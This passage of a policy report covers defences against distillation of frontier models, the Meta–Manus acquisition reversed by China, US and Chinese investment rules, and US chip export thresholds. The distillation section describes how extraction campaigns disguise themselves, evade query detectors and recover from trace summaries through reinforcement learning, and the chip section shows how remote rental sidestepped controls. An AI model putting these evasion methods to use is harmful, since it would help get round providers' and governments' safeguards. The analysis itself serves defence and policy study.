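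Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how well a provider can detect distillation from the text of requests alone, with no payment or network data to link accounts. Khilar planted groups of 50 distilling accounts in real chatbot traffic and looked each week for accounts whose questions had shifted in the same direction. On 17 weeks of data that Khilar had not used to design it, the detector caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. It caught campaigns disguised as ordinary use in 50% to 96% of weeks. Some disguises evaded every detector, but a student model trained on the answers from those campaigns gained at most 42% as much as one trained on answers from an easily detected campaign.

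These conditions favoured the detectors, though. The planted accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts under watch, whereas a distiller with 50 accounts among 100,000 customers would make up 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. Honest testing also raised false alarms, with groups of accounts running a standard maths benchmark flagged in about 80% of weeks. And if a distiller relays real people's requests, their text may contain nothing unusual. Khilar argues that query monitoring can stop some distillation but not all of it, which seems right.

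Monitoring was more useful when Khilar already knew some of the accounts in a campaign. Under favourable assumptions, the method could use 30% of the accounts to identify nearly all of them. Warnings from other companies could supply those first accounts, and Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Sharing also matters because a company that defends itself alone may only divert distillers to other developers' models, as Z.AI's alleged switch from Fable to another American developer's model suggests.

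Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, compared finding distillers to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", but thought that coordination between American developers could help, according to Newsday. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends such coordination, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise it or what legal protection competitors would need.

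### Hiding the reasoning

Providers can also withhold the most useful part of the output. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replace their models' full reasoning traces with summaries. Anthropic has added further protections, including limits on how new API customers can edit earlier parts of a conversation. In October, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that, under its new methods, distillers were extracting "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

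That would be a large improvement, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. The remainder could also be substantial, since one per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba is about 1.5 million, more than DeepSeek needed to distil R1.

A fall in reasoning tokens also does not necessarily reduce what a student model learns by the same amount. *The Distillation Game* found that students learn less from summaries than from full traces. But Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that such tests stop too early, because a serious developer would follow distillation with reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of a 3B Llama model on a teacher's full traces and another on material derived from its summaries and final answers. The first copy did better immediately after distillation,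 but after reinforcement learning the two performed essentially the same on the harder maths tests.

Models distilled from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini showed a similar pattern. The experiments covered only mathematics and small student models, so the result may not hold for a model the size of Kimi K3. But the explanation is plausible at any size, because the summaries only have to provide a cold start for reinforcement learning. A provider could hide more, but only by removing steps that customers want even if they don't plan to train a model, such as the steps of a proof they asked for.

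### Answers that teach less

Instead of hiding its reasoning, a provider can change it so that students learn less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this while the teacher is writing. Before choosing each token, the provider adjusts the token's score:

adjusted score = z/T + λ · d

Here z is the ordinary score and T is the temperature, as in the softmax formula. The new term, d, estimates how much the token would harm a student trained on it, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The provider doesn't know which model the distiller will train, so it calculates d using its own substitute student.

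Suppose three possible next words have probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. If the adjustment adds 1 to the second word's score and nothing to the others, the probabilities become 0.30, 0.64 and 0.06. The teacher now usually outputs the second word, which was already plausible but is worse for training.

Honest customers receive the altered text too. On school maths problems, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, found that the method cost the student about 40% of its accuracy and the teacher 20%. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, instead have a second model rewrite each finished trace to make it less useful for training while keeping the answer correct. The results differ widely:

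| Defence and test | Loss to the student | Loss of accuracy for honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling, Libon and colleagues | about 40% | 20% |
| Antidistillation sampling, weak, Javaheri and colleagues | almost none after reinforcement learning | 10% |
| Antidistillation sampling, moderate, Javaheri and colleagues | almost none after reinforcement learning | 30% |
| Antidistillation sampling, strong, Javaheri and colleagues | lasting | 86% |
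| Trace rewriting, Ma and colleagues | up to 61.3% | none: accuracy rose by about 3% on one test and 22% on another |

Antidistillation sampling looks impractical on these figures. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% loss in accuracy would probably be too much for a commercial provider, and the student still recovered at that level. The loss in accuracy also understates the damage to the teacher's output. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows cases where the final answer was right but the reasoning switched languages or broke into meaningless fragments. It proposes a small add-on, trained in advance, that changes only the teacher's choices among likely words, and reports near-original accuracy and more natural text.

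Trace rewriting appears not to harm honest users, but the experiment's setup favoured it. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter 120 billion, so the rewriter could correct the teacher's mistakes. OpenAI could not do this for its best model, because it has no much stronger one. Ma and colleagues also tested only fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the student would still perform worse after reinforcement learning.

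Accuracy also measures only the final answer. Customers use visible reasoning to see how a model reached its answer, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that this strengthens their trust in the model. A reasoning trace rewritten to teach a student model badly may also be a poor explanation for a person. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, try to keep the information useful to human readers, but Ma and colleagues say this gentler approach has only a limited effect on student models.

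Rewriting can also put a hidden mark in the traces. Ma and colleagues added a secret association between a trigger and a response to 10% of a teacher model's traces, then questioned student models trained on the traces. Using 20 test questions, they detected the mark in at least 99% of trials, with false alarms in no more than 2%. The teacher's accuracy did not fall.

A watermark doesn't stop anyone from training on a model's answers, so it deters distillers only if being caught has consequences. It also can't show how a developer obtained the text, which may have come from a public website.

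### Should providers secretly alter answers?

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies "subtly alter responses" for users suspected of distillation, to "attenuate the payoffs" of the distillers' campaigns. The alterations could include shallower reasoning, a different but correct route to the answer, or changes of style, according to SecureWorld. Companies would not tell the suspects, but would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes that affected them.

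Giving a distiller subtly worse answers has an advantage over banning it, because a banned distiller knows it has been caught and can try another account. A distiller that doesn't notice the change may keep paying for the answers and train its model on them.

The Next Web objected that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers "with no way to know". A customer blocked by mistake can at least complain or go to a competitor. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, though Anthropic may still charge for legitimate requests it blocks. If a provider wrongly suspected 0.1% of a million honest customers, 1,000 would get worse answers. Altering answers could also harm innocent users who share an account with a distiller, such as a company whose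 API credentials a reseller has stolen.

The agencies reply that secrecy is necessary, because a distiller who knew about the alteration would work around it. Changing only the style of a correct answer would do a wrongly suspected customer little harm, as the agencies' supporters could argue, but shallower reasoning could leave a programmer with a bug that the normal model would have found. The mildest changes are also likely to hinder a distiller least, if their effects fade after reinforcement learning as those of weak antidistillation sampling did.

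The alterations may not stay secret either, because Chinese companies check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, according to the advisory. The promise to inform researchers is also hard to keep, because a provider must first recognise them, and Khilar's detector could not distinguish benchmarking from distillation. Secret alteration is easiest to defend when a provider already has enough evidence to ban the account. An open block or an identity check is fairer to a customer who merely looks unusual.

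### What protection costs the provider

Stricter checks cost a provider sales, because some honest customers will not wait or hand over identity documents. Limits on editing earlier messages can also inconvenience developers who shorten long conversations to save money. Javaheri and colleagues expect customers to prefer a better model with weaker defences to a well-protected one that is harder to use, so a provider that protects its model more than its competitors do may lose business to them.

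Measures against distillation also reduce researchers' access to models. Hiding reasoning traces makes it harder to study how a model reaches its answers, and a university team running thousands of test questions can resemble a distillation campaign. Special access for approved researchers would help, but it would suit established institutes better than students working independently.

A provider can reduce these drawbacks by protecting only the most dangerous abilities. Javaheri and colleagues consider Fable's restrictions on hacking questions a sensible trade-off, although they also inconvenience security professionals. But much of what distillers want is general reasoning and programming ability, which is also what most customers pay for.

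The surest protection is to keep a model from general release. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. But by withholding these models, Anthropic gives up most of their potential customers, and rivals can still learn from the weaker ones it sells.

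## Who may buy or fund an AI company

A buyer who acquires a whole AI developer gets its code, data and engineers, so defences against distillation make no difference. Governments therefore review purchases of AI companies and investments in them, but first they have to decide which companies count as theirs. A startup can move its registration to another country, as Manus did to Singapore, but it may never be able to change its nationality if that depends on where engineers built the product.

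### How Manus left China

Manus began as a Chinese product. Its founder, Xiao Hong, had already run a software company in Wuhan. According to the legal publisher Chambers, engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022, developed the early version. A Singapore company with the same name followed in about 2023, well before there was a product to sell.

Manus's product, an agent released in March 2025, can, for example, open a file of job applications, score them against a user's criteria and write up a ranking. Chinese state media and commentators celebrated it as the next DeepSeek, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The comparison was generous, because Manus built a framework that works with existing Western models, whereas DeepSeek trains its own, as China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus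 After Meta's Deal Falls Through* (2026) explains.

Benchmark's $75 million funding round that spring gave one of its partners a seat on Manus's board. The press reported a valuation of about $500 million, which Manus never confirmed. Some people in Washington thought the deal helped a rival, and John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, criticised it publicly. Semafor reported in May 2025 that the Treasury had asked Benchmark about the deal. Benchmark's lawyers had apparently concluded that the new limits on investing in Chinese AI did not apply, partly because Manus did not train its own models.

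Manus then moved its head office and core team to Singapore and dismissed staff in China. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and its annual revenue had passed $100 million. Companies make this move partly because they can raise foreign money more easily from Singapore, according to *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026). Moving can also help them deal with conflicting American and Chinese rules, as O’Melveny notes. The practice is nicknamed "Singapore-washing", though some companies move elsewhere. HeyGen, which makes AI video, started in Shenzhen and moved to Los Angeles, and Benchmark led its $60 million funding round in 2024.

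Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025. Neither company disclosed the price, and press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. A Meta spokesperson told Nikkei Asia that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. These changes were reassuring for American officials, but Chinese officials might object to them.

### The order to undo the purchase

China's commerce ministry responded within two weeks, saying on 8 January that it would assess the deal against the laws on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. In March, officials called Xiao and Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing. The same month, Meta said that the deal met all legal requirements and that it expected a good outcome, according to Quartz (2026).

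The NDRC issued the order on 27 April in a one-line statement that gave no reasons. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported that the statement prohibited a foreign acquisition of Manus and required all the parties to withdraw, without naming Meta. O'Melveny says this was the first time China had used its foreign investment security review, in force since 2021, to undo a completed deal.

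China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment within China that a foreign investor makes "directly or indirectly". The security review rules apply to purchases that give a foreigner control of a business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. If the purchase is complete, officials can order the buyer to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation. But the legal basis is less obvious here because Meta had bought a Singapore company, so officials needed some reason to treat the purchase as an investment within China.

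Chambers suggests an answer based on the order's wording, which refers to "the Manus project" and not to any company. On this reading, the product, the technology and most of the team stayed the same when the business moved, so Chinese officials could treat the Beijing research, the move and the sale as one continuous matter. Chambers acknowledges that this is a reconstruction, since the order gives no explanation.

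A simpler argument for the order is that Meta indirectly acquired control of Chinese businesses. Two Beijing affiliates of Manus were still active when the order came, according to TechNode (2026). If the Singapore company controlled them, Meta gained control of them by buying it, which is much closer to what the law plainly covers. It is less clear that two remaining affiliates could justify cancelling the purchase of the whole company.

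Chinese officials could have used other laws, but these would have worked less well. O'Melveny explains that export controls and data rules do not let regulators reverse a change of ownership. Merger law does, but a merger case would have taken a long time, and regulators would have had to provide evidence of harm to competition and publish their reasons. A security review decision needs no public explanation, and nobody can appeal it.

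### How China enforced the order

China could not seize shares in Singapore, and a Singapore court would not normally enforce another government's administrative order. China's strongest leverage was probably over the two founders. Reuters reported that the authorities had stopped them from leaving China after the March meetings, according to Quartz. The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance to stay rather than a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter, as Chambers recounts. Guidance may have constrained a founder in Beijing almost as much as a ban.

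Meta also had its business in China to consider, even if Chinese officials never mentioned it. Facebook is blocked there, but Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024, roughly nine times what it reportedly paid for Manus. Meta chose not to contest the order, as Stanciuc notes, so no judge or arbitrator has tested the legal reasoning behind it.

Chambers argues that the parties probably had some warning of the order. The review rules let officials question the parties, ask for more documents and offer approval with conditions, so a prohibition usually means that such talks have failed. This is a reasonable account of how the system normally works, but neither side has said whether such talks took place in this case.

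### What happened to the money and the technology

The separation took about four months. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, and Meta's own employees had to stop using Manus for internal projects. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta told them in an internal memo to move existing work onto its own systems because it was "sunsetting" Manus. On 11 August Manus announced its return to independence and said it would delete some users' data created since the day of the purchase, to meet "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2B Deal*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Affected customers had less than two weeks to save their work.

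Meta appears to have got its money back. Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan, all earlier shareholders in Manus, bought the shares from Meta for $2 billion, according to a person close to Manus cited in Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). HongShan (also known as HSG) is the Chinese firm that split from America's Sequoia Capital in 2023. The early investors had reportedly sold their stakes to Meta some months before, so these three were probably buying back what they had sold.

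The buyers may have got a bargain. According to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), The Information reported in June that Manus's annualised revenue had reached about $500 million, up from $100 million when Meta bought it. If both that figure and the $2 billion price are right, Meta sold the company for about what it had paid, even though revenue had grown fivefold. Reports of the buyback do not name Benchmark as a buyer, so the American investor whose investment caused the first dispute may have kept its profit.

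In October Manus's parent raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. The company had left China to find capital, but it was considering a joint venture incorporated there. That could allow it to raise more through a share listing in Hong Kong, though not before 2027.

The technology is harder to return than the shares, because former Manus employees had worked in Meta's Singapore office for months and Meta's engineers will keep what they learned from them. But much of Manus's value lay in its customers and in a team that could keep improving the product, and China took those away from Meta.

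### American rules on buying and funding AI companies

**Inbound review** in the United States is the job of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury. The committee has 45 days to review a foreign purchase of an American business and another 45 to investigate it. It can approve the deal, impose conditions or send it to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it. If the parties never notified the committee, it can open a case years after the deal closed.

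Congress widened these powers in 2018. Since then, according to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), CFIUS has also been able to review some minority investments in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and some deals have required advance notice. The wider powers gave the committee no obvious role in the Manus case, because the buyer was American.

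**Outbound restrictions** are newer. President Biden ordered them in August 2023, and the Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025. An American investor has to check whether the target counts as Chinese and then what kind of AI it develops:

| What the Chinese company develops | What the American investor must do |
|---|---|
| An AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if mainly on biological sequences | Stay out |
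| An AI system intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Stay out |
| An AI system trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal |
| An AI system intended for hacking tests, digital forensics or controlling robots | Notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal |

Epoch AI estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than half the threshold for a ban. Under the compute thresholds alone, an American could have invested in Moonshot at that point as long as they reported it. The rule might not have covered a company like Manus at all, because it relied on other developers' models.

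Under this rule, a company registered abroad can still count as Chinese. It does if its headquarters or main place of business is in China, or if Chinese citizens, companies or funds own at least half of it. Chinese citizens living in Singapore count towards that half unless they also have American citizenship or permanent residence. How much moving helped Manus therefore depended on who still owned it.

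As exceptions to the rule, Americans may generally buy publicly traded shares and may buy out all of a company's Chinese owners if the company will no longer count as Chinese afterwards. Meta's purchase seems to fit the buyout exception, which would explain why Meta stressed that no Chinese owners would remain. American rules thus encouraged this kind of sale, which China decided to forbid.

Congress put the outbound programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence bill. The Act covers more technologies than the January 2025 rule, including hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing, and more countries, including Russia and Iran. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations, and the January 2025 rule applies until those take effect.

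### Chinese rules on selling and moving them

**Security review** in China, run jointly by the NDRC and the commerce ministry, resembles review by CFIUS. A foreign investor must notify them before taking control of a business in a sensitive sector. An investor with less than half the shares can still count as having control if it can influence decisions about staff, finance or technology. Zhou describes three stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days, about five months in total, and officials can extend the last stage. They may also review a deal that nobody reported.

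**Export controls** cover technology on a government list, which prohibits some exports and restricts others by requiring a licence. TechNode says that core AI algorithms are on the restricted part of the list, and that the parties to the Manus deal reportedly skipped the required procedures. But Chambers points out that the entry on speech technology and AI interfaces covers only those designed specifically for Chinese and the languages of China's minorities, and finds no public evidence that Manus's technology falls under it. The narrower reading is more convincing because it follows the text of the list. If the controls don't cover Manus's technology, that may be another reason why China relied on security review.

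**Outbound rules** are the biggest change of 2026. Security review was built for foreigners buying Chinese companies, not for Chinese companies moving themselves abroad, as Conventus Law observes. The State Council, China's cabinet, addressed this with a Regulation on Outbound Investment that took effect on 1 July. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* gives a translation. Three of its provisions bear directly on a company like Manus:

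- Individuals who live in China now count as investors, alongside companies. The law firm Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) warns that this could reach a foreign founder who spends enough time in China to run a business there.
- Nobody may get round the export list by posting engineers overseas, training people there or giving technical guidance from China. Some investors had treated these as a legal grey area.
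- Officials may review any overseas investment or transfer of assets that could affect national security, and may order the parties to undo a deal they have already completed.

Work on the regulation had lasted more than a year. The State Council approved it on 17 April, ten days before the order to Meta, according to the law firm Freshfields. The idea did not come from the Manus case, though the case may have made the government more determined. In August the NDRC also proposed extending its own outbound investment rules to individuals, according to Caixin's *China’s Draft Outbound Investment Rules Target Individuals, Tighten Oversight* (2026).

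**Limits on American investment** are the least certain part of the system. In April, the NDRC and other agencies reportedly told several private technology companies to reject American capital unless the government approved it. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) names Moonshot as one of them, citing unnamed sources, and later reports add StepFun. Reuters first reported that regulators had told ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, about similar limits, then corrected its report to say only that regulators had decided on them. No Chinese official confirmed any of this, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*. A company that receives informal instructions like these has no published rule to follow or challenge.

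### TikTok as a comparison

The TikTok dispute was similar, with the two governments' roles reversed. In 2017 ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app, and merged it with TikTok. CFIUS reviewed the purchase afterwards, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business. Musical.ly's founders had built it in Shanghai, with an office in California, though Chambers calls it a US company. The United States was therefore claiming authority over one Chinese-founded company's purchase of another, on the basis of the app's American users and operations.

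Two weeks after Trump's order, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its restricted export list. This covered TikTok's algorithm, which chooses the videos each person sees, so ByteDance would need a Chinese licence to sell it. In 2023 the commerce ministry said that any sale of TikTok would involve exporting technology and so need approval.

Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025. The deal closed a year later. A new joint venture with majority American ownership took over the US business, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. China did not stop the sale, but it influenced what the sale included. ByteDance licensed the algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American users' data.

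Export control worked for China in the ByteDance case because the company still held the algorithm and the buyers needed it. Manus had already changed owners when Chinese officials acted, and its technology may not have been on the export-control list. The security review order was less targeted, but it could apply to a completed deal.

The two governments also treated the companies differently. Congress published its reasons for the TikTok law, and ByteDance could argue its case up to the Supreme Court. ByteDance lost, but other companies could read the judgment and see which risks had mattered. The Manus order was one line long, so a startup founder in Beijing can learn very little from it about how to sell a company lawfully.

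### The governments' reasons and investors' objections

American officials worry about the help that comes with American investment in Chinese developers more than the money itself. They argue that investors also bring management help, contacts, credibility and access to further funding, which could speed up the development of technology with military uses. This argument is plausible for a small startup with a well-known American firm on its board, but much weaker for a large developer with rich Chinese backers or for an individual American who owns a few shares through a fund.

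China says it supports international business as long as companies follow legal procedures, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Reuters reported that Chinese officials also feared the Manus sale would encourage other startups to move advanced technology offshore. When the NDRC proposed its new outbound rules, it complained about countries that demand data or force owners to dispose of shares, which sounds much like the TikTok case.

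Chambers makes the industrial argument more openly than the government does. China offers startups skilled engineers, large amounts of data, good infrastructure and cheap electricity. If founders use these to build a company and then sell it to a large American firm, China loses its best companies just as they become valuable. The buyer may also want to remove a future competitor.

The argument has some merit, but the policy could backfire. Investors fund startups because a few will sell for a lot of money, and an American technology company is often the highest bidder. Zhou advises founders and investors that they can no longer assume such a sale is possible. Some founders may respond by building their companies in China for Chinese buyers. Others may leave China before they write any code, when officials have no technology to protect yet.

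Investors also complain that they can't tell where the limits are. Mayer Brown notes that the new Chinese regulation doesn't explain how its security reviews will work in practice. The rules restrict the movement of some skilled people in sensitive sectors, but the government has not said which sectors, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Controls Outbound Investments*. Manus had shown how a company could structure itself to avoid clear rules, and vague ones make that harder. But they also deter investors from deals that the government would have allowed. O'Melveny expects slower approvals and suggests that buyers consider approaching the NDRC before closing a deal, even if the target has left China.

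The rules can also conflict. The Chinese regulation lets the government punish a foreign company that discriminates against Chinese investors or cuts off normal business with them. Mayer Brown points out that a company could face this punishment just for obeying another country's restrictions. An American fund that refuses a Chinese partner because of US law could, in principle, lose its right to invest in China.

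While officials were drafting the Treasury rule, American venture firms complained that they would have to investigate a target's owners, plans and computing before investing, and that a young company might not know how much compute its next model would need. The numerical thresholds at least give the firms something to check.

### What happened to cross-border funding

American investors used to take part in much of the funding of Chinese AI companies. The Georgetown research group CSET counted 401 deals between 2015 and 2021 that included American investors. Those funding rounds were worth $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in that period. These figures overstate the American share because they include money from other investors in the same rounds.

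American venture investment in China began falling before the outbound rules. Across all industries, it dropped about 70%, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook figures that Reuters reported. The rules could not have caused that drop, because it came the year before Biden's order and more than two years before the Treasury's rule took effect. China had cracked down on its own technology companies in 2021, and its pandemic lockdowns were hurting business. Fear of future American rules probably also contributed.

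Chinese direct investment in the United States also fell, from about $46 billion in 2016 to $5 billion in 2018, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. CFIUS had become stricter, but over the same period China had started to block what it called "irrational" purchases of foreign trophy assets, so it is hard to say how much each government contributed to the fall. These totals cover every industry, and AI was a small part of them.

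Evidence since January 2025 comes mostly from individual deals, and Chinese developers have not obviously suffered. In January 2026, Moonshot raised $700 million at a $10 billion valuation and StepFun reportedly raised $717 million, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune attributes much of this kind of funding to government bodies and state-backed companies. Z.AI and MiniMax each raised more than $500 million that month by listing in Hong Kong. Americans can generally buy such shares once they trade publicly, so the Treasury's rule has not cut these two companies off from American investors.

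Manus is the clearest before-and-after case. An American firm led its $75 million round in 2025. Its October 2026 round was more than six times as large, and every investor named in the announcement was a Chinese company or a firm with deep roots in China. Manus had far more revenue by then, and investors everywhere were putting large sums into AI, so the larger round does not prove that American capital was easy to replace. Small, lesser-known startups would be a better test because they are the most likely to need a foreign investor's contacts as well as its money.

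## How US chip controls work, and whether they have slowed Chinese developers

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Supporters of the American controls often quote the remark, while critics point out that DeepSeek released R1 six months later.

### How a chip comes to need a licence

Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips, but the United States can control their export through the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip is covered, because the factories depend on American software and machines. An exporter then has to establish how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who will use it and what for.

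BIS measures power with a number called total processing performance (TPP). The basic step in AI computing is the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The definition is in the chip entry of the control list, which BIS reprinted in full in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

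The 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Including it makes results comparable across bit lengths, since a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Nvidia's H200 can do about 989.5 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832.

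A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could split one powerful chip into several small ones that each fell below the limit. The list has an upper and a lower tier for data-centre chips:

| Tier | A chip qualifies with either |
|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 |
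| Lower | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 and density of 3.2 to 5.92 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside all of these tests. Its TPP is 2 × 148 × 8, or 2,368, which is 32 points too low for the first test in the lower tier. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, too low for the second test.

For sales to China, there is now a further limit. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and exchanges data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second:

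| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB per second) | An application to sell it to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case-by-case review |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | BIS presumes it will refuse |

Upper-tier chips need a licence for some countries but not others. The strictest rules apply to more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries needs a licence wherever it is located. Some uses, such as military ones, also require a licence, even for chips that fall below the performance thresholds.

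### What Nvidia could sell, and what it sold

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered chips such as the A100, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, only if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia found this gap within weeks. It lowered the speed to 400 gigabytes per second without reducing processing power and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS dropped the speed test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and barred both chips.

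In the meantime, Chinese companies could lawfully buy the H800, which had the full processing power of the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800s. Its success is therefore evidence of what a Chinese developer could do under a rule with a large gap, and much weaker evidence about the effect of later rules. DeepSeek still had to set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, partly because the H800 had slower links between chips.

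Nvidia then designed the H20, and analysts expected it to ship more than a million of them in 2024. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, although the chip was still below the published thresholds. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging purchases. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April, before the licence requirement took effect. It sold none to customers in China in the following quarter and about $50 million worth in the one after that.

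President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China for a 25% fee to the US government (JD Supra, 2026). The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which his administration had blocked eight months earlier. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a press release that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026).

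The January 2026 rule imposes several of those conditions. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and sales to China may not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users from China and seven other places. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample of each batch. Chips made in Taiwan therefore enter the United States for testing and are subject to a 25% import tariff. The tariff lets the government collect its fee without taxing exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

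Very few H200s seem to have reached China under this rule. Before it took effect, David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Nvidia told investors in February that it had approval for small amounts but had earned nothing from them. According to Bessent, orders were still scarce in November. BIS expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year.

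The rule is also, oddly, stricter on Chinese companies' data centres abroad than on shipments to China. BIS reviews exports of an H200 to Shanghai case by case, but presumes it will refuse the same chip if a Chinese company wants it for its own data centre in Malaysia. The chip is arguably safer in Malaysia, because American officials can at least ask to inspect the site.

### Renting chips abroad

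Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid these controls by renting computing capacity over a network instead of buying chips. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling such capacity was not an export, and reaffirmed that view in 2014. The data centre had imported the chips lawfully, and the customer received only the results of the computation.

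The Wall Street Journal traced one such arrangement in November 2025. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold 32 racks containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat installed them in Jakarta for INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai. Each step was apparently legal, although INF Tech could not have bought the chips itself.

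Larger deals followed. The Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. There is no good public estimate of how much computing Chinese companies rent in total, because customers and data-centre operators have little reason to disclose their contracts.

### The November 2026 rule

The BIS rule released on 16 November treats renting remote access to AI chips more like buying the chips. Following an executive order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI". BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations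 as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

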